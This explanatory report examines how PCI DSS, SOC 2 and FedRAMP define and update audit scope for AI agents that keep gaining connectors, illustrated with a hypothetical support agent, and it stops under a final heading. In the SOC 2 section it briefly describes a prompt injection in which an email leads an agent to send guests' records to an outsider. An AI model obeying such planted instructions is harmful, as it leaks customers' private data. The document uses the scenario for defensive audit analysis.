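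A company can keep a component out of scope by isolating it from the card data, which is called segmentation. The component must be unable to affect the security of card data even if an attacker takes it over, and the assessor has to verify that the isolation is adequate. On a "flat" network, one without adequate segmentation, everything is in scope. PCI SSC's *Guidance for PCI DSS Scoping and Network Segmentation* (2017) acknowledges that many organisations struggle to work out where PCI DSS controls apply.

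#### Keeping the card-data scope current

PCI SSC requires an organisation to document and confirm the scope of its assessment at least once every 12 months and after any significant change. Companies that provide services to others have had to do so at least every six months since 31 March 2025, because their networks are usually larger and change more often. For organisations that must meet the extra requirements in an appendix to the standard, the interval is three months, according to WithPCI, a website that reproduces the standard with commentary.

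For each confirmation, the organisation itself traces the flows of card data, finds every place that stores, processes or transmits it, and identifies connected systems and outside parties with access. The search must extend beyond the environment as currently defined. PCI SSC suggests using data-discovery tools, which can find card numbers in unexpected places such as error logs. A similar search for bank details would probably have found the refund spreadsheet. The assessor must still check the scope separately during the assessment.

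PCI SSC's *What is meant by "significant change" in PCI DSS?* lists changes that an organisation must at least evaluate, including any change in the flow or storage of card data, new software in the cardholder data environment, and changes to outside suppliers that support it. If an agent already works with card data, a new connector could fall under several of these. According to WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.2*, if a change is significant, the organisation must confirm that all applicable requirements are in place on the new or changed systems and update its documentation.

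PCI DSS also covers card data that arrives through a channel the company never intended for it, such as a card number that a customer types into a support ticket. The company can either bring the ticket system into scope and secure it, or securely delete the number and take steps to stop customers sending card data that way. Few scope rules are this definite about growth behind an existing connector.

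#### Where connectivity fails with agents

The connectivity rule can miss an agent that links two otherwise separate systems. The shared drive and the customer database might be on separate network segments with no route between them, so a reviewer checking the firewall settings would find nothing wrong. But an agent with access to both may carry data from one to the other. Revilla points out in *PCI DSS and the AI Agent Era* that, in payment systems, a language model that uses a tool server inherits that server's access. The reviewer therefore has to count the agent itself as a connection.

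Counting it that way brings too much into scope, because an agent that connects to everything has much the same effect as a flat network. If one of its six systems holds card data, the other five may also come into scope. The assessment becomes expensive, and assessors may spend as long on harmless systems as on dangerous ones.

The best reply is to divide the work. PCI SSC's new AI guidance advises against giving one AI system all three of the following: access to sensitive data, a channel to the outside and unrestricted untrusted input. Pogorelec reports that when a job needs all three, the guidance recommends splitting it among agents with different permissions. A company can also keep real card numbers away from the agent. PCI SSC's *AI Principles* suggest using payment tokens, which stand in for card numbers, as well as single-use or shortened numbers.

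Revilla, who founded the payment software project jPOS, argues that PCI DSS does not address AI agents and does not fit them well. This is a fair criticism of the standard's access-control requirements, which assume either human users or conventional service accounts, but it is less convincing about scope. The phrase "could impact the security" of card data applies to an agent as well as to a server, and the *AI Principles* confirm that AI systems in a PCI DSS environment must meet the standard's requirements.

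### Intended purpose

Another approach is to define the scope by the system's purpose. The support agent exists to answer customers' questions about their orders and products, so the assessment covers whatever it needs to do that. A purpose changes less often than a list of connectors, and customers can understand it without knowing how the system works. Defining the scope by purpose also gives the company a reason to refuse some additions.

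PCI SSC's AI guidance, published in October 2026, comes closest to this approach in the payments industry. It recommends that organisations define an AI system's purpose, permissions and data access before selecting or deploying it, and limit it to what its tasks require. The guidance is advisory, and the ordinary PCI DSS scope rule takes precedence.

Setting the scope by purpose works poorly for the shared drive. The agent can read both the manuals and the refund spreadsheet, but it needs only the manuals, so the spreadsheet is out of scope. The rule therefore leaves out data that the company never meant to expose, which is often the data that most needs checking. The system can also grow without anyone changing the statement of purpose. "Answering customers' questions" could justify connecting a sales mailbox, and later the recordings of every phone call.

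A supporter could reply that purpose should limit the agent's permissions, while a different rule sets the scope of the audit. The assessor would then report anything the agent can reach but does not need as a fault. The *AI Principles* also tie access to need, advising companies not to give AI systems access to information that the systems don't need for their operation. Purpose works well for this. For example, if the assessor finds that the agent can open the accounts folder and nobody can give a good reason for it, the assessor reports that access as a fault.

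### Auditing the process that admits changes

Under all the rules so far, the assessor examines particular components, which change faster than anyone can examine them. One alternative is to audit the process by which the company approves changes. The argument for this is that if the company reviews every new source properly, customers can have some confidence in sources that don't exist yet. A process audit also doesn't delay individual changes, so staff have less reason to avoid it.

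Assessment programmes already use part of this idea. According to FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026), assessors are shifting towards verifying "processes and outcomes, not just review of static documents". PCI DSS requires service providers to check at least every three months that staff are following procedures, including those for managing changes, and the people who do the work may not do the checking. The *AI Principles* add that PCI DSS's change-management requirements apply equally to AI systems. PCI SSC also expects some organisations to assess the impact of a change before making it, because a single change to network rules can bring whole network segments into scope (WithPCI).

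Neither FedRAMP nor PCI SSC relies on process alone, and an example in PCI DSS shows why. One requirement is that someone review the settings of network controls, and another is that someone else confirm the reviews took place. A company could meet the second requirement even if every reviewer had missed a dangerous setting, so PCI SSC requires both.

A process audit has the same weakness with the shared drive. Suppose an employee asked for the connection, a manager approved it, and a reviewer opened three folders and saw manuals. The records are complete and everyone followed the process, but the agent can still read customers' bank details. If someone had saved the spreadsheet after the approval, even a perfect review would have missed it. The process also cannot catch changes that bypass it, such as a supplier's update to a hosted model.

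Testing a sample of approvals can easily find no problems even when several of the approved sources are unsafe. If a company approves 200 new sources in a year and four of them expose data that they shouldn't, an assessor who picks 25 at random has only about a 42% chance of including at least one of the four, and may not recognise the mistake even then.

The case for process audits is much stronger if the assessor also examines the resulting system. The assessor can compare all live connections with the approval records to find connectors that bypassed the process. The assessor can also directly test every source that holds sensitive data and a random sample of the rest. The conclusion should then state the findings about the process separately from which sources were tested.

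### A decision procedure

No single rule suits every kind of growth, but the rules combine well because they answer different questions. A company and its assessor could proceed as follows:

1. Name the protected data and adopt the data-handling test as the basic scope rule. It follows the data wherever the data goes, which is what customers care about.
2. Write down the agent's purpose and remove any access that the purpose doesn't require.
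3. Treat everything the agent's accounts can still open as likely to be used, unless a control outside the model blocks it.
4. Attach a dated list of what the assessor examined, including the versions of the model and tools.
5. Add further checks for the ways in which this particular system is expected to grow.

| Kind of growth | Rules to combine | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A new connector | Connectivity and data handling | What the agent can now carry between the new source and the old ones |
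| New data behind an old connector | Data handling | Regular searches for protected data, with a duty to secure or delete what turns up |
| Memory or training data | Data handling and purpose | What the system keeps, for how long, and who can read it |
| A new ability | Dated list and data handling | Whether tests of the old model or tool still hold for the new one |
| Frequent small additions | Change process and data handling | All live connections against approvals, and direct tests of the sensitive sources |

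A new ability often doesn't change the scope. If customers had attached passport scans to tickets, the ticket system already stored protected data and was in scope before the agent could read images. But the audit evidence is now less useful, because the assessor tested an agent that could not read the scans. The dated list will show that the model is a new version, so the company will know to repeat those tests.

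For the shared drive, the second step matters most. The agent needs the manuals, so the company limits the agent's account to that folder, and the agent can no longer access the spreadsheet. The manuals folder is still a new connection, so the company has to search it for customer data and check who can edit it. Until an assessor has examined the folder, the company should describe it to customers as in scope but not yet assessed.

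## Describing a changing system in a SOC 2 report

Management sets the scope of a SOC 2 examination by writing a system description, whereas FedRAMP has a fixed rule for deciding what is in scope. The auditor's opinion covers the system described and the controls that management lists for it. For an AI agent that keeps gaining connectors, the value of the report depends largely on how precisely management describes the connectors and the changes to them.

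### How management sets the scope

Management first decides which part of the business to describe. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria for judging controls. Its *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2023) allows an examination to cover a whole organisation or a single subsidiary or division. The company behind the support agent could therefore commission a report on its support department alone. A buyer who looks only at the name on the cover might assume that the report also covers the sales department's AI tools.

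Management also chooses among the five categories in that title. Nearly every SOC 2 report includes security, and the other four are optional. ATPI (2025), a travel company, chose security and availability for a report on its booking system. If the support company made the same choice, its auditor would check who can open customer records. The auditor would not apply the extra criteria on whether the system processes data completely and accurately, or those on disposing of confidential information, which matter if the agent has a memory.

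Management then writes the description and signs an assertion, a formal statement that the description is accurate and the controls are adequate. Prog Leasing (2026), which runs a lease-to-own service, wrote its description to help readers assess the risks of dealing with its system. That purpose suggests that a connector belongs in the description if a customer would want to know about it before handing over data.

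The auditor judges the description and the controls by separate sets of criteria, according to FEI Daily. An auditor can therefore find that the controls worked well but the description left out something important. The opinion on the controls covers only what the description covers. The auditor of Digital Realty, a data-centre company, examined the "controls stated in the description", so the opinion would not have covered any control that management left out.

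According to Linford & Co, the auditor often drafts the description and the company checks it. Management is still responsible for the text, but the auditor ends up judging their own writing. If the system is growing, an auditor who starts from last year's description may also not know about connectors that staff have added since, and a manager skimming a familiar document can easily overlook the gap. Comparing the draft with a current inventory is an easy way to catch it.

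### A date or a period

In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the description is accurate and the controls are suitably designed on a single date. METR's report is a Type 1 report for 1 August 2025. 51sec's *Everything about SOC 2 Type I* (2023) explains that the auditor does no testing beyond a "test of one", looking at a single example to confirm the description or design of a control.

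A Type 2 report covers a period, and the auditor also tests whether the controls worked during it. 51sec gives six months as the minimum, with exceptions. ATPI's report, for example, covers only the three months from December 2024 to February 2025. Prog Leasing and ANS (2025), a British IT services company, each chose 12 months.

A short audit period lets a company report on recent changes sooner, but it gives the auditor less evidence. If staff perform a control once a quarter, a three-month period includes it only once, so the auditor can't tell whether they would have remembered it the next time.

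A Type 2 report suits a growing agent better than a Type 1 report because only the Type 2 report requires management to disclose significant changes during the period. But Type 2 reports can be slow to arrive. ANS's management signed its assertion on 13 October 2025, 74 days after the end of the period. If the support company followed the same timetable and added a connector on the first day of a 12-month period, customers would wait more than 14 months for a report that covered it.

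### What the description has to contain

The AICPA's *2018 SOC 2® Description Criteria* (2025) sets out nine criteria for writing and judging a description. Plante Moran's *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019) highlights two that were new in that version. One requires management to disclose certain security incidents and other system failures. The other requires it to disclose its principal service commitments, meaning its main promises to customers about the service. The auditor judges the controls by whether they give reasonable assurance that the company will keep these promises, so a company that promises little has a lower standard to meet.

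#### Components and boundaries

Management has to describe the system's infrastructure, software, people, procedures and data. For the support agent, the software would include the agent and its connectors, and the data would include tickets, customer records and any text the agent sends to the model's supplier.

How much detail to give is a matter of judgement. One company might write that its agent "connects to customer-support systems", while another might provide a table of connectors with the permissions and start date of each, and an auditor could accept either. The first description would still be accurate after the company had added five more connectors. This saves the company from having to update it, but makes it nearly useless to a reader who wants to know what the agent can reach.

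#### Suppliers inside and outside the description

A subservice organisation is a supplier whose controls the company needs, alongside its own, to keep its commitments. The support agent's model supplier probably qualifies, because it receives customers' messages and the company depends on it to protect them.

Management can treat such a supplier in two ways. Under the carve-out method, management describes what the supplier does and the kinds of controls it assumes the supplier has. The auditor tests how the company monitors the supplier, but not the supplier's controls. METR's report, for example, excludes Amazon's hosting services from its scope. Under the inclusive method, the description also covers the relevant part of the supplier's system, the supplier signs its own assertion, and the auditor tests the supplier's controls. A large model supplier is unlikely to agree to that for one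 customer, so most companies that rent a model will probably have to carve out the supplier.

After a carve-out, the reader needs a second report. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees audits of US public companies, describes a similar problem in financial audits, using the example of a bank's trust department that uses an outside firm to process its data. An auditor who relies on the trust department's work may need to consider the controls at both organisations.

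Even both reports together can leave a gap in coverage. If the support company's reporting year ends in December and the model supplier's ends in September, the supplier's latest report doesn't cover October to December. The carve-out can also hide a new ability. If the supplier replaces its text-only model with one that can read images, and the support company's description mentions only "a hosted language model", the description remains true but readers have no way to learn that the agent can now read the passport scans in old tickets.

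#### Significant changes

The ninth criterion applies only to Type 2 reports. It requires management to give the relevant details of significant changes to the system and its controls during the period, if the changes bear on the company's commitments to customers.

A connector to customers' bank details would clearly meet this test, and a new article in the public help centre would not. A series of small additions is harder to judge. If the company connects six minor sources over a year, management may reasonably judge each one insignificant, even though the agent can do far more in December than in January. The criterion doesn't specify how many small changes add up to a significant one. A sensible practice is to compare the inventories from the first and last days of the period and describe the total difference.

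That comparison still will not show new data available through an existing connector unless the inventories list the kinds of data in each source as well as its name.

### The criteria for controls

The description criteria determine what readers learn about the system, while the trust services criteria determine what the auditor tests. Four parts of the trust services criteria matter most for a growing agent:

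| Criterion | What the company must do | Evidence for a new connector | Growth it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3.4 | Identify and assess changes that could significantly affect its internal controls | A risk assessment from before the launch | New data that nobody thinks of as a change |
| CC6 | Restrict access to systems and data, and remove access that is no longer appropriate | Approval of the agent's account and later reviews of its permissions | Access through an employee's account |
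| CC8.1 | Authorize, test and approve changes to infrastructure, data, software and procedures | A change ticket with test results | A connector that staff switch on without a ticket |
| CC9.2 | Assess and manage risks from suppliers and partners | A review of the firm behind the connected system | An update that the supplier makes after the review |

Each criterion comes with points of focus, which are characteristics that the company and its auditor can consider when deciding whether the controls meet the criterion. For example, Cloudaware's *CC3.4-5 Assess Changes in Vendor and Business Partner Relationships* reproduces one about changes in relationships with suppliers. A company would have good reason to apply it if a model supplier started keeping customers' prompts for longer.

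A yearly supplier review is unlikely to catch such a change promptly. HITRUST's *Why Yesterday's TPRM Approaches Won't Work Against Today's Threats* warns that a supplier's abilities can change after approval and that new dependencies on models can appear. HITRUST sells certifications, so it stands to gain from this warning, but suppliers of hosted models do make such changes.

Access reviews can miss AI agents that use people's accounts. In *AIエージェントでSOC 2のアクセス管理に盲点*, a Japanese article about such agents, 三村 (2026) recommends that companies review their agents' identities, permissions, logs and retirement under CC6.1 to CC6.3, CC8.1 and CC9.2. Suppose a manager is reviewing who can open the contracts folder and approves an employee who needs it. The employee's AI assistant uses the same account, so the manager has also approved the assistant's access without thinking about it. An auditor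 who later tests the review will find that it took place on time and that the manager approved every name.

The AICPA updated the points of focus in October 2022. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* lists accurate data-flow diagrams and a rule that nobody approves or tests their own changes among the updates, and presents both as requirements. But Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* notes that, under the AICPA's guide, a company's controls do not have to address every point. The company and the auditor decide whether the controls meet the criterion as a whole. A clean report therefore doesn't guarantee that a company has a data-flow diagram, so a customer should ask for one to see where an agent can carry information.

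### A connector that goes live in month 8

Suppose the company behind the support agent commissions a Type 2 report for the calendar year. On 1 January the agent reads tickets, customer records and help articles. On 1 August the company connects it to a billing system hosted by an outside firm. The agent can now read invoices and issue refunds.

#### What management has to disclose

The description has to be accurate for the whole year, so management needs to describe the system before and after the change. Management should add the billing system to the components, describe the invoices and the new ability to issue refunds, and list the controls over both. If the company needs the hosting firm's controls to keep its commitments, management also has to describe the firm as a subservice organisation.

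This change is clearly significant, so the ninth criterion also applies. A useful disclosure could be short: "On 1 August we connected the support agent to our billing system. Before that date, the agent could not read invoices or issue refunds." Management should also check the change against its existing promises. If the company's terms require a member of staff to approve every refund, the company may have broken that commitment on the day it connected the agent.

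#### What the auditor samples

The auditor mostly tests the records that controls leave behind. For each control, the auditor first obtains a population, which is the full list of occasions in the period when the control should have operated, and then picks a sample from it. The following figures are invented:

| Control | Population for the year | Items that concern the billing connector | Sample |
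|---|---|---|---|
| Someone approves and tests each change | 240 change tickets | 1 | 25 |
| Managers review accounts at the end of each quarter | 4 reviews | 2 (September and December) | 2 |
| A supervisor checks the agent's refunds daily | 153 days, from 1 August | 153 | 25 |

If the auditor picks change tickets at random, there is only about a 10% chance that the sample includes the ticket for the billing connector. The quarterly reviews are more likely to provide relevant evidence. If the auditor picks two of the four, only one of the six possible pairs (March and June) misses the period after the connector went live. But a September or December review is relevant only if the managers included the agent's account. The daily refund check began with the connector, so every day in that sample is relevant to it.

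An auditor who has read the disclosure may deliberately choose the billing ticket for testing, which is the strongest practical reason for management to disclose the change while the auditor is still planning the tests. A Type 2 report lists the tests and their results, but it usually refers to "a sample of changes" without naming them, so customers have to ask whether the auditor looked at this connector. A SOC 3 report, such as the one from Salesforce, is a shorter version for the general public and leaves out the tests.

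All these probabilities depend on the list of 240 being complete. If an employee had switched on the connector without filing a ticket, the auditor could test every ticket and still miss the connector unless they also compared the list with the agent's live connections.

The new controls also have to start on time. If the supervisor began checking refunds on 1 October, the agent would have issued refunds for 61 days without that check. The auditor would have to decide whether other controls, such as a low limit on each refund, were enough during that time. If they were not and the gap was serious, the auditor would qualify the opinion, which means stating an exception to it. Management can respond in a final section of the report, as ANS did to the problems its auditor found. The auditor's opinion does not cover that section, so readers should treat it as the company's own account.

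#### What the opinion covers for August to December

The auditor gives one opinion for the whole year, with no separate conclusion about the last five months. If the description includes the billing connector, a clean opinion covers the agent for 212 days without the connector and 153 days with it.

The wording would be the same if the connector had gone live on 20 December, even though the auditor would then have at most 12 days of evidence about it. A reader can tell these cases apart only if the description gives the date of the change, so a disclosure without a date is much less useful.

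If management leaves the connector out of the description and the auditor finds out, the auditor should ask management to correct the omission if it is material, and should qualify the opinion on the description if management refuses. If the auditor never learns about the connector, customers may receive a clean opinion for all 12 months that does not cover the controls over invoices and refunds, because management did not list them.

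### Bridge letters

A customer who reads the report in April will want to know what has happened since the reporting period ended in December. Companies often respond with a bridge letter, a short statement that usually covers about three months after the period's end. In it, management typically states that it knows of no material changes to the company's controls, or lists the changes it knows of.

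No auditor examines the letter, so customers have only management's word that it is accurate. It still has some value because it commits a named manager to a statement on a particular date, and customers may have a claim against the company if the statement is false.

The usual wording also suits AI agents poorly. Suppose that in February the company connects the agent to recordings of customers' phone calls. Staff file a ticket, test the connector and approve it under the same controls as before. A letter saying that the controls have not materially changed would be true, yet the agent could now search thousands of private conversations. A better letter would list the agent's connectors, model version and kinds of data on 31 December and again on the date of the letter. The company should be able to compile this list easily from its inventory.

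The next annual report will cover the same months, so an auditor will eventually examine some of what management said in the letter. If the auditor took as long as ANS's did, customers would wait about a year for that report on the phone recordings.

Some later changes, such as METR's switch to a new internal service, appear in the report itself. Readers of a bridge letter have to compare the letter with the report themselves.

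### Connectors that customers switch on themselves

So far the company has controlled its own agent. Suppose it also sells the agent to other businesses, whose administrators can choose from a menu of connectors. A hotel chain buys it with the three standard connectors and switches on nine more, including ones to the managers' mailboxes and the guest database.

Several organisations now control different parts of the system. The agent's vendor is responsible for the connector software, storing access tokens safely and keeping the hotel's data separate from other customers' data. The hotel decides which connectors to switch on, which accounts they use and which staff can question the agent. The firms that host the mailboxes and the guest database are responsible for their own systems. Contracts and privacy law, not the SOC 2 report, determine who is legally liable if guests' data leaks. But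 the hotel alone decided to give the agent that data, so in practice it has to answer for that decision.

The vendor's description addresses part of this by listing complementary user entity controls. The vendor assumed when designing the system that its customers would have these controls, which are necessary for it to keep its own commitments. For example, customers might be expected to promptly remove access for administrators who leave. The vendor's auditor does not test whether customers do this but assumes in its opinion that they do, so the hotel has to check its own controls against the list before relying on the report.

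The list is also narrower than many customers expect. Limiting a connector to a few mailboxes may protect the hotel's guests without being necessary for any promise the vendor made. Management could then leave it off the list and mention it only as general advice, or omit it entirely.

As a result, the report can be accurate and still cover little of the hotel's deployment. Suppose the description names the three standard connectors and the auditor tested the agent with those. The hotel uses 12, so the auditor examined a quarter of them. Under the upper-bound formula for data flows between systems, three sources allow at most 6 flows and 12 allow at most 132, so the auditor examined less than 5% of the possible flows.

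That figure is somewhat harsh, because the vendor's controls over access tokens and the separation of customers' data apply to all 12 connectors. But those controls would not prevent the most worrying failure, in which a prompt injection in an email to a manager makes the agent send guests' records to an outsider. The access tokens would remain secret, the hotel's data would stay separate from other customers' data, and every control in the vendor's report might have worked as described.

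The ninth criterion doesn't help the hotel either. The vendor's software hasn't changed, so the vendor has no significant change to disclose, even though the hotel's agent has gone from 3 connectors to 12.

A vendor may not be able to audit what thousands of customers choose to connect, but it can control the connectors it offers. It could make new connectors read-only by default, require an administrator to approve each one and keep a log that the customer can export. If management includes these safeguards in the description, the auditor can test them. The hotel would still need its own inventory and someone to review the combinations, because only the hotel knows what is in its mailboxes.

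### The AICPA's two proposals of 2026

The AICPA is now revising both sets of criteria. A news release carried by Targeted News Service announced a draft of new trust services criteria on 28 October 2026, so earlier statements that the AICPA had proposed nothing on AI for SOC 2 are out of date. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA is also piloting a separate certification for AI systems and agents with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.

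Umesh (2026) reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that the October draft would combine overlapping criteria, remove some that are no longer needed and add requirements in areas that need more attention. This goes further than the 2022 update, which left the criteria unchanged (EY, 2022). Companies that have matched their controls to the current criteria would probably have to redo some of that work.

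The draft also contains new points of focus on AI. They cover:

- AI governance and the monitoring of models
- prompt manipulation and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data that a model learns from or uses
- the management of training data
- the disclosure of AI-generated outputs
- risks from automated decisions

The point on prompt manipulation would give the auditor a clear reason to test how the support agent responds when a customer's ticket contains hidden instructions. The point on training data would matter if the company began training a model on old conversations. Model monitoring could help reveal a supplier's update that changed how the agent behaves.

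None of these points would by itself bring a connector into scope, because they concern how well the company controls the system, and management would still decide which system to describe. Their effect within that system is also uncertain. If the AICPA keeps its present approach to points of focus, companies will not have to address each one, and an auditor could accept a control environment that deals with prompt manipulation only indirectly. The requirements added to the criteria themselves would matter more.

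The AICPA is accepting comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, but companies may adopt them early. Many customers will wait longer to see the results. A report for calendar year 2028 would arrive in about March 2029 if it took as long as ANS's. AI systems can already fall within a SOC 2 examination, and KPMG advises auditors and companies to work out when AI is relevant to an examination and how it may affect the system description.

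The second proposal would update the criteria for the description itself. O'Bannon (2026) reported on 17 November, in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, that the AICPA was seeking comments on it. It could affect scope more directly than the October draft because the description criteria govern what management has to disclose about components, suppliers and changes.

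People who rely on reports about AI agents would benefit most from a requirement to list each connector with its permissions and start date. Management could then no longer write a description so general that it stays true however much the agent grows. Readers would also benefit from guidance on when several small additions amount to a significant change, and from a requirement to say which connectors customers can add and whether the auditor tested them. The nine existing criteria apply until the AICPA adopts a revision, but they already allow management to disclose these details, and customers can ask for them in their contracts.

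## Sorting changes after certification under FedRAMP

Customers who rely on a SOC 2 report may wait more than a year to read about a new connector. FedRAMP requires much faster disclosure. A provider that changes a certified service must decide how serious the change is, which determines whether it notifies its government customers beforehand, afterwards or not at all. In most cases the provider makes this decision itself and can go ahead without anyone's permission.

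### What FedRAMP certifies

FedRAMP certifies a particular packaged cloud product, not the company that sells it. FedRAMP's Minimum Assessment Scope determines what belongs to the product. Each certification has a class, from A, which gives agencies the least assurance, to D, which gives the most. *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, matches Classes B, C and D to the levels formerly called Low, Moderate and High. Class A is a new, transitional class for providers that plan to move up.

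Once a product is certified, each agency decides for itself whether to use it. A later change can therefore weaken the evidence behind the certification and also alter a risk that an agency has already accepted. For example, an agency that let an AI support agent read its tickets might have rejected the product if the agent could also issue refunds.

### Why FedRAMP gave up advance approval

FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, a page the programme keeps for reference, describes the old procedure. The provider met the agency official who had authorized the service and presented an analysis of how the change would affect security. Unless they agreed that the change was routine, the provider hired an independent assessor, who studied the proposal and wrote a test plan. The official had to approve the request and the plan before the provider could start making the change. Afterwards the assessor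 tested the result, and the official reviewed it again and could make the provider fix problems or restore the previous version. For small changes, the official could accept a letter from the assessor instead of the full plan and report.

FedRAMP (2025) quotes a December 2023 statement from the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, that a change request often took 4 to 12 months. FedRAMP blamed the delays on a few overburdened agency security teams. The estimate comes from an industry that wanted faster approvals, and FedRAMP did not publish its own measurements alongside it.

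Delays of that length would be especially awkward for an AI agent. If a provider added one connector a month to the commercial version, the government's version would always be four connectors behind if each approval took four months, and 12 behind if each took 12 months.

In its April 2025 draft of the new rules, FedRAMP called the old process a "devastating bottleneck" and argued that it harmed security by obstructing improvements. FedRAMP also objected that a single agency could block a change to a service that many agencies shared. The process also encouraged providers to run separate versions for government customers, which FedRAMP considered worse and more expensive than the commercial ones.

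The White House Office of Management and Budget had already asked for a process that lets providers release changes without advance government approval but still gives the government "the visibility and information it needs". FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications*, the version of the rules used in a pilot, quotes the memorandum containing this request.

FedRAMP published its first notification requirements in June 2025 for 20x, its newer type of certification. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) opened the process to services with the older Rev5 type and set a goal that most Rev5 providers would adopt it by the end of 2026. At that stage, a Rev5 provider needed all its active agency customers to agree before it switched, according to FedRAMP's *Rev5 Balance Improvement Releases*. The Consolidated Rules for 2026, which FedRAMP released in June, make notification mandatory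 for both types on a fixed timetable.

### The decision sequence

FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) requires providers to work through these questions in order:

1. Is the change significant, meaning "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system"? If not, the notification rules don't apply.
2. Is it likely to change the certification class of the whole service? If so, the service needs a new assessment.
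3. Is it a routine recurring change, one that the provider makes regularly as part of operating the service or fixing vulnerabilities? If so, the provider should not send a formal notice.
4. Is it transformative, meaning that it brings substantial new security risks that need an in-depth assessment? If so, the provider must notify customers before and after making it.
5. If it is none of these, it is adaptive, and the provider must notify customers afterwards.

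FedRAMP expects most changes that don't happen regularly to be adaptive. Under its tests, an adaptive change takes some planning and needs only minimal changes to security plans, and the provider checks afterwards that existing functions still work. A transformative change alters the service's risk profile, needs a separate project with its own budget, or requires the provider to rewrite much of its security documentation. A small service may go years without a transformative change, while the largest providers may make several a year.

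The order of the questions matters because a provider considers whether a change is routine before considering whether it is transformative. Suppose a provider releases new connectors on the first Monday of every month. These releases fit FedRAMP's definition of "regularly", which is consistent, predictable and repeated, at set intervals and following a documented plan. The provider could therefore call each batch routine and send no notices.

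That would be a poor reading, because FedRAMP describes routine changes as typical maintenance and service delivery, and it lists a new AI capability that integrates an outside service as an example of a transformative change. But someone following the five questions literally could reach that reading in good faith. The April 2025 draft guarded against this more clearly by requiring providers to choose the most serious category that was likely to apply, a requirement that the final rules do not include.

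The final rules are also stricter because they count routine recurring changes as significant, which the draft did not. A provider must therefore keep records of how it evaluated these changes and show the records to FedRAMP on request. Agencies don't receive the records by default.

### Deadlines and notices

| Type of change | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | No notice | No notice |
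| Adaptive | No notice | Notice within 10 business days of finishing |
| Transformative | Initial plans at least 30 business days before starting; final plans at least 10 business days before | Notice within 5 business days of finishing, and another within 5 business days of completing verification |

After a transformative change, the provider also has 30 business days from finishing to publish updated user guides and similar documents.

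Suppose the company behind the support agent sells it to federal agencies and plans to start connecting it to an outside firm's billing system on Monday 12 April 2027. If the change is transformative, agencies must receive the initial plans by 1 March and the final plans by 29 March. If the company finishes the work on 16 April, it must report that by 23 April. If it treats the same change as adaptive, agencies may hear nothing until 30 April, two weeks after the agent gained access to invoices. That is 60 days later than they would have received the initial plans for a transformative change.

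The company must also report within five business days of completing verification, but no rule sets a deadline for completing it. The notice must include a timetable for verification, so an agency can at least see whether the company is late. The stricter April 2025 draft required an assessor to start testing within one day of a transformative change and recommended finishing within seven.

Every notice must give the type of change, explain why the provider chose that type, and describe the effect on customers. It must also include the provider's impact analysis and the name and title of whoever approved the change. The provider publishes each notice in a form people can read and in JSON, a structured format that software can process. Notices go to FedRAMP and to every agency that uses the service. The independent assessor receives them only if the provider has agreed to that.

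In an emergency, a provider may make even a transformative change first and then supply all the notices and complete the assessment. FedRAMP can also require a particular provider to get advance approval for changes again as part of a formal corrective action plan.

### When the rules become mandatory

| Type of certification | New certifications | Existing certifications | End of grace period |
|---|---|---|---|
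| 20x | 4 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | First independent assessment started after 1 January 2027 |
| Rev5 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 June 2027 |

Providers of either type could adopt the rules voluntarily from 4 July 2026. FedRAMP's *Important Deadlines* rules out extensions to the grace periods. A service that has not complied by the end of its grace period loses its certification until it does. On 13 October 2026, FedRAMP added references to related security controls but did not change the categories or deadlines.

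In December 2026 a federal buyer may therefore find providers using two different processes for handling changes. Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* that in November the AI company Perplexity became the first to obtain a full Class C certification under 20x. Perplexity's certification came after the July date, so the notification rules already apply to it. A provider with an older Rev5 certification may still be asking agencies to approve its changes, so a buyer should ask which process it follows.

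### FedRAMP's AI examples

FedRAMP's current rules contain two examples about AI, while the draft guidance of May 2025 contained none. Adding models to an approved AI service is an adaptive change if it doesn't expose federal customer data to new services. Adding an AI capability is a transformative change if it affects that data differently from existing capabilities, such as by integrating a new third-party service or training on the data.

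Applied to the support agent, these examples give fairly clear answers for the most common changes:

| Change | Likely type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a second model on the model service already in use | Adaptive | No new service receives agencies' data |
| Move to a different supplier's model | Transformative | A new outside company receives agencies' tickets |
| Connect to an outside firm's billing system | Transformative | The agent uses a new third-party service and can issue refunds |
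| Train a model on agencies' old tickets | Transformative | FedRAMP gives training on federal customer data as an example |

In both examples, the type of change depends on where the data goes and what the provider does with it. Neither example directly covers a model that can do more with the data it already has. If the company replaces a text-only model with one from the same supplier that can read images, no data reaches a new service, so the change resembles the adaptive example. But it also resembles the transformative example because it affects the data in a different way: the agent can now read the passport scans attached to old tickets and might quote from them in a reply.

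The definitions are a better guide here than the examples. The agent might disclose passport details, a substantial risk that nobody considered when assessing a text-only agent. The company should therefore treat the change as transformative, even though the adaptive example would be easier to cite in a hurry.

### Hard cases

#### A new access token

FedRAMP lists "generating or refreshing API or access tokens" as an example of a routine change. This is sensible for replacing expired tokens, but a new connector may also need nothing more than a token. An engineer could connect an agent to the billing system by creating a token and pasting it into the agent's settings, then describe the work as routine.

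FedRAMP's examples show that similar changes can be classified differently depending on whether they happen regularly. Fixing a vulnerability is normally routine, but replacing every physical firewall to fix one is not, because nobody does that regularly. Replacing an old token is also routine, but creating the first token for a new system is not, because it happens only once. FedRAMP first published the token example in its May 2025 guidance, where it also warned providers not to use its examples as a checklist.

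A provider can apply this by asking on its change form whether the token gives access only to a system the agent could already reach, with the same or fewer permissions. If so, creating the token is routine. If not, the provider should classify the new connection, regardless of how little work it took. The provider should ask the same question about firewall rule updates, another of FedRAMP's routine examples, because one new rule can open a route to a whole system.

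#### Small changes that add up

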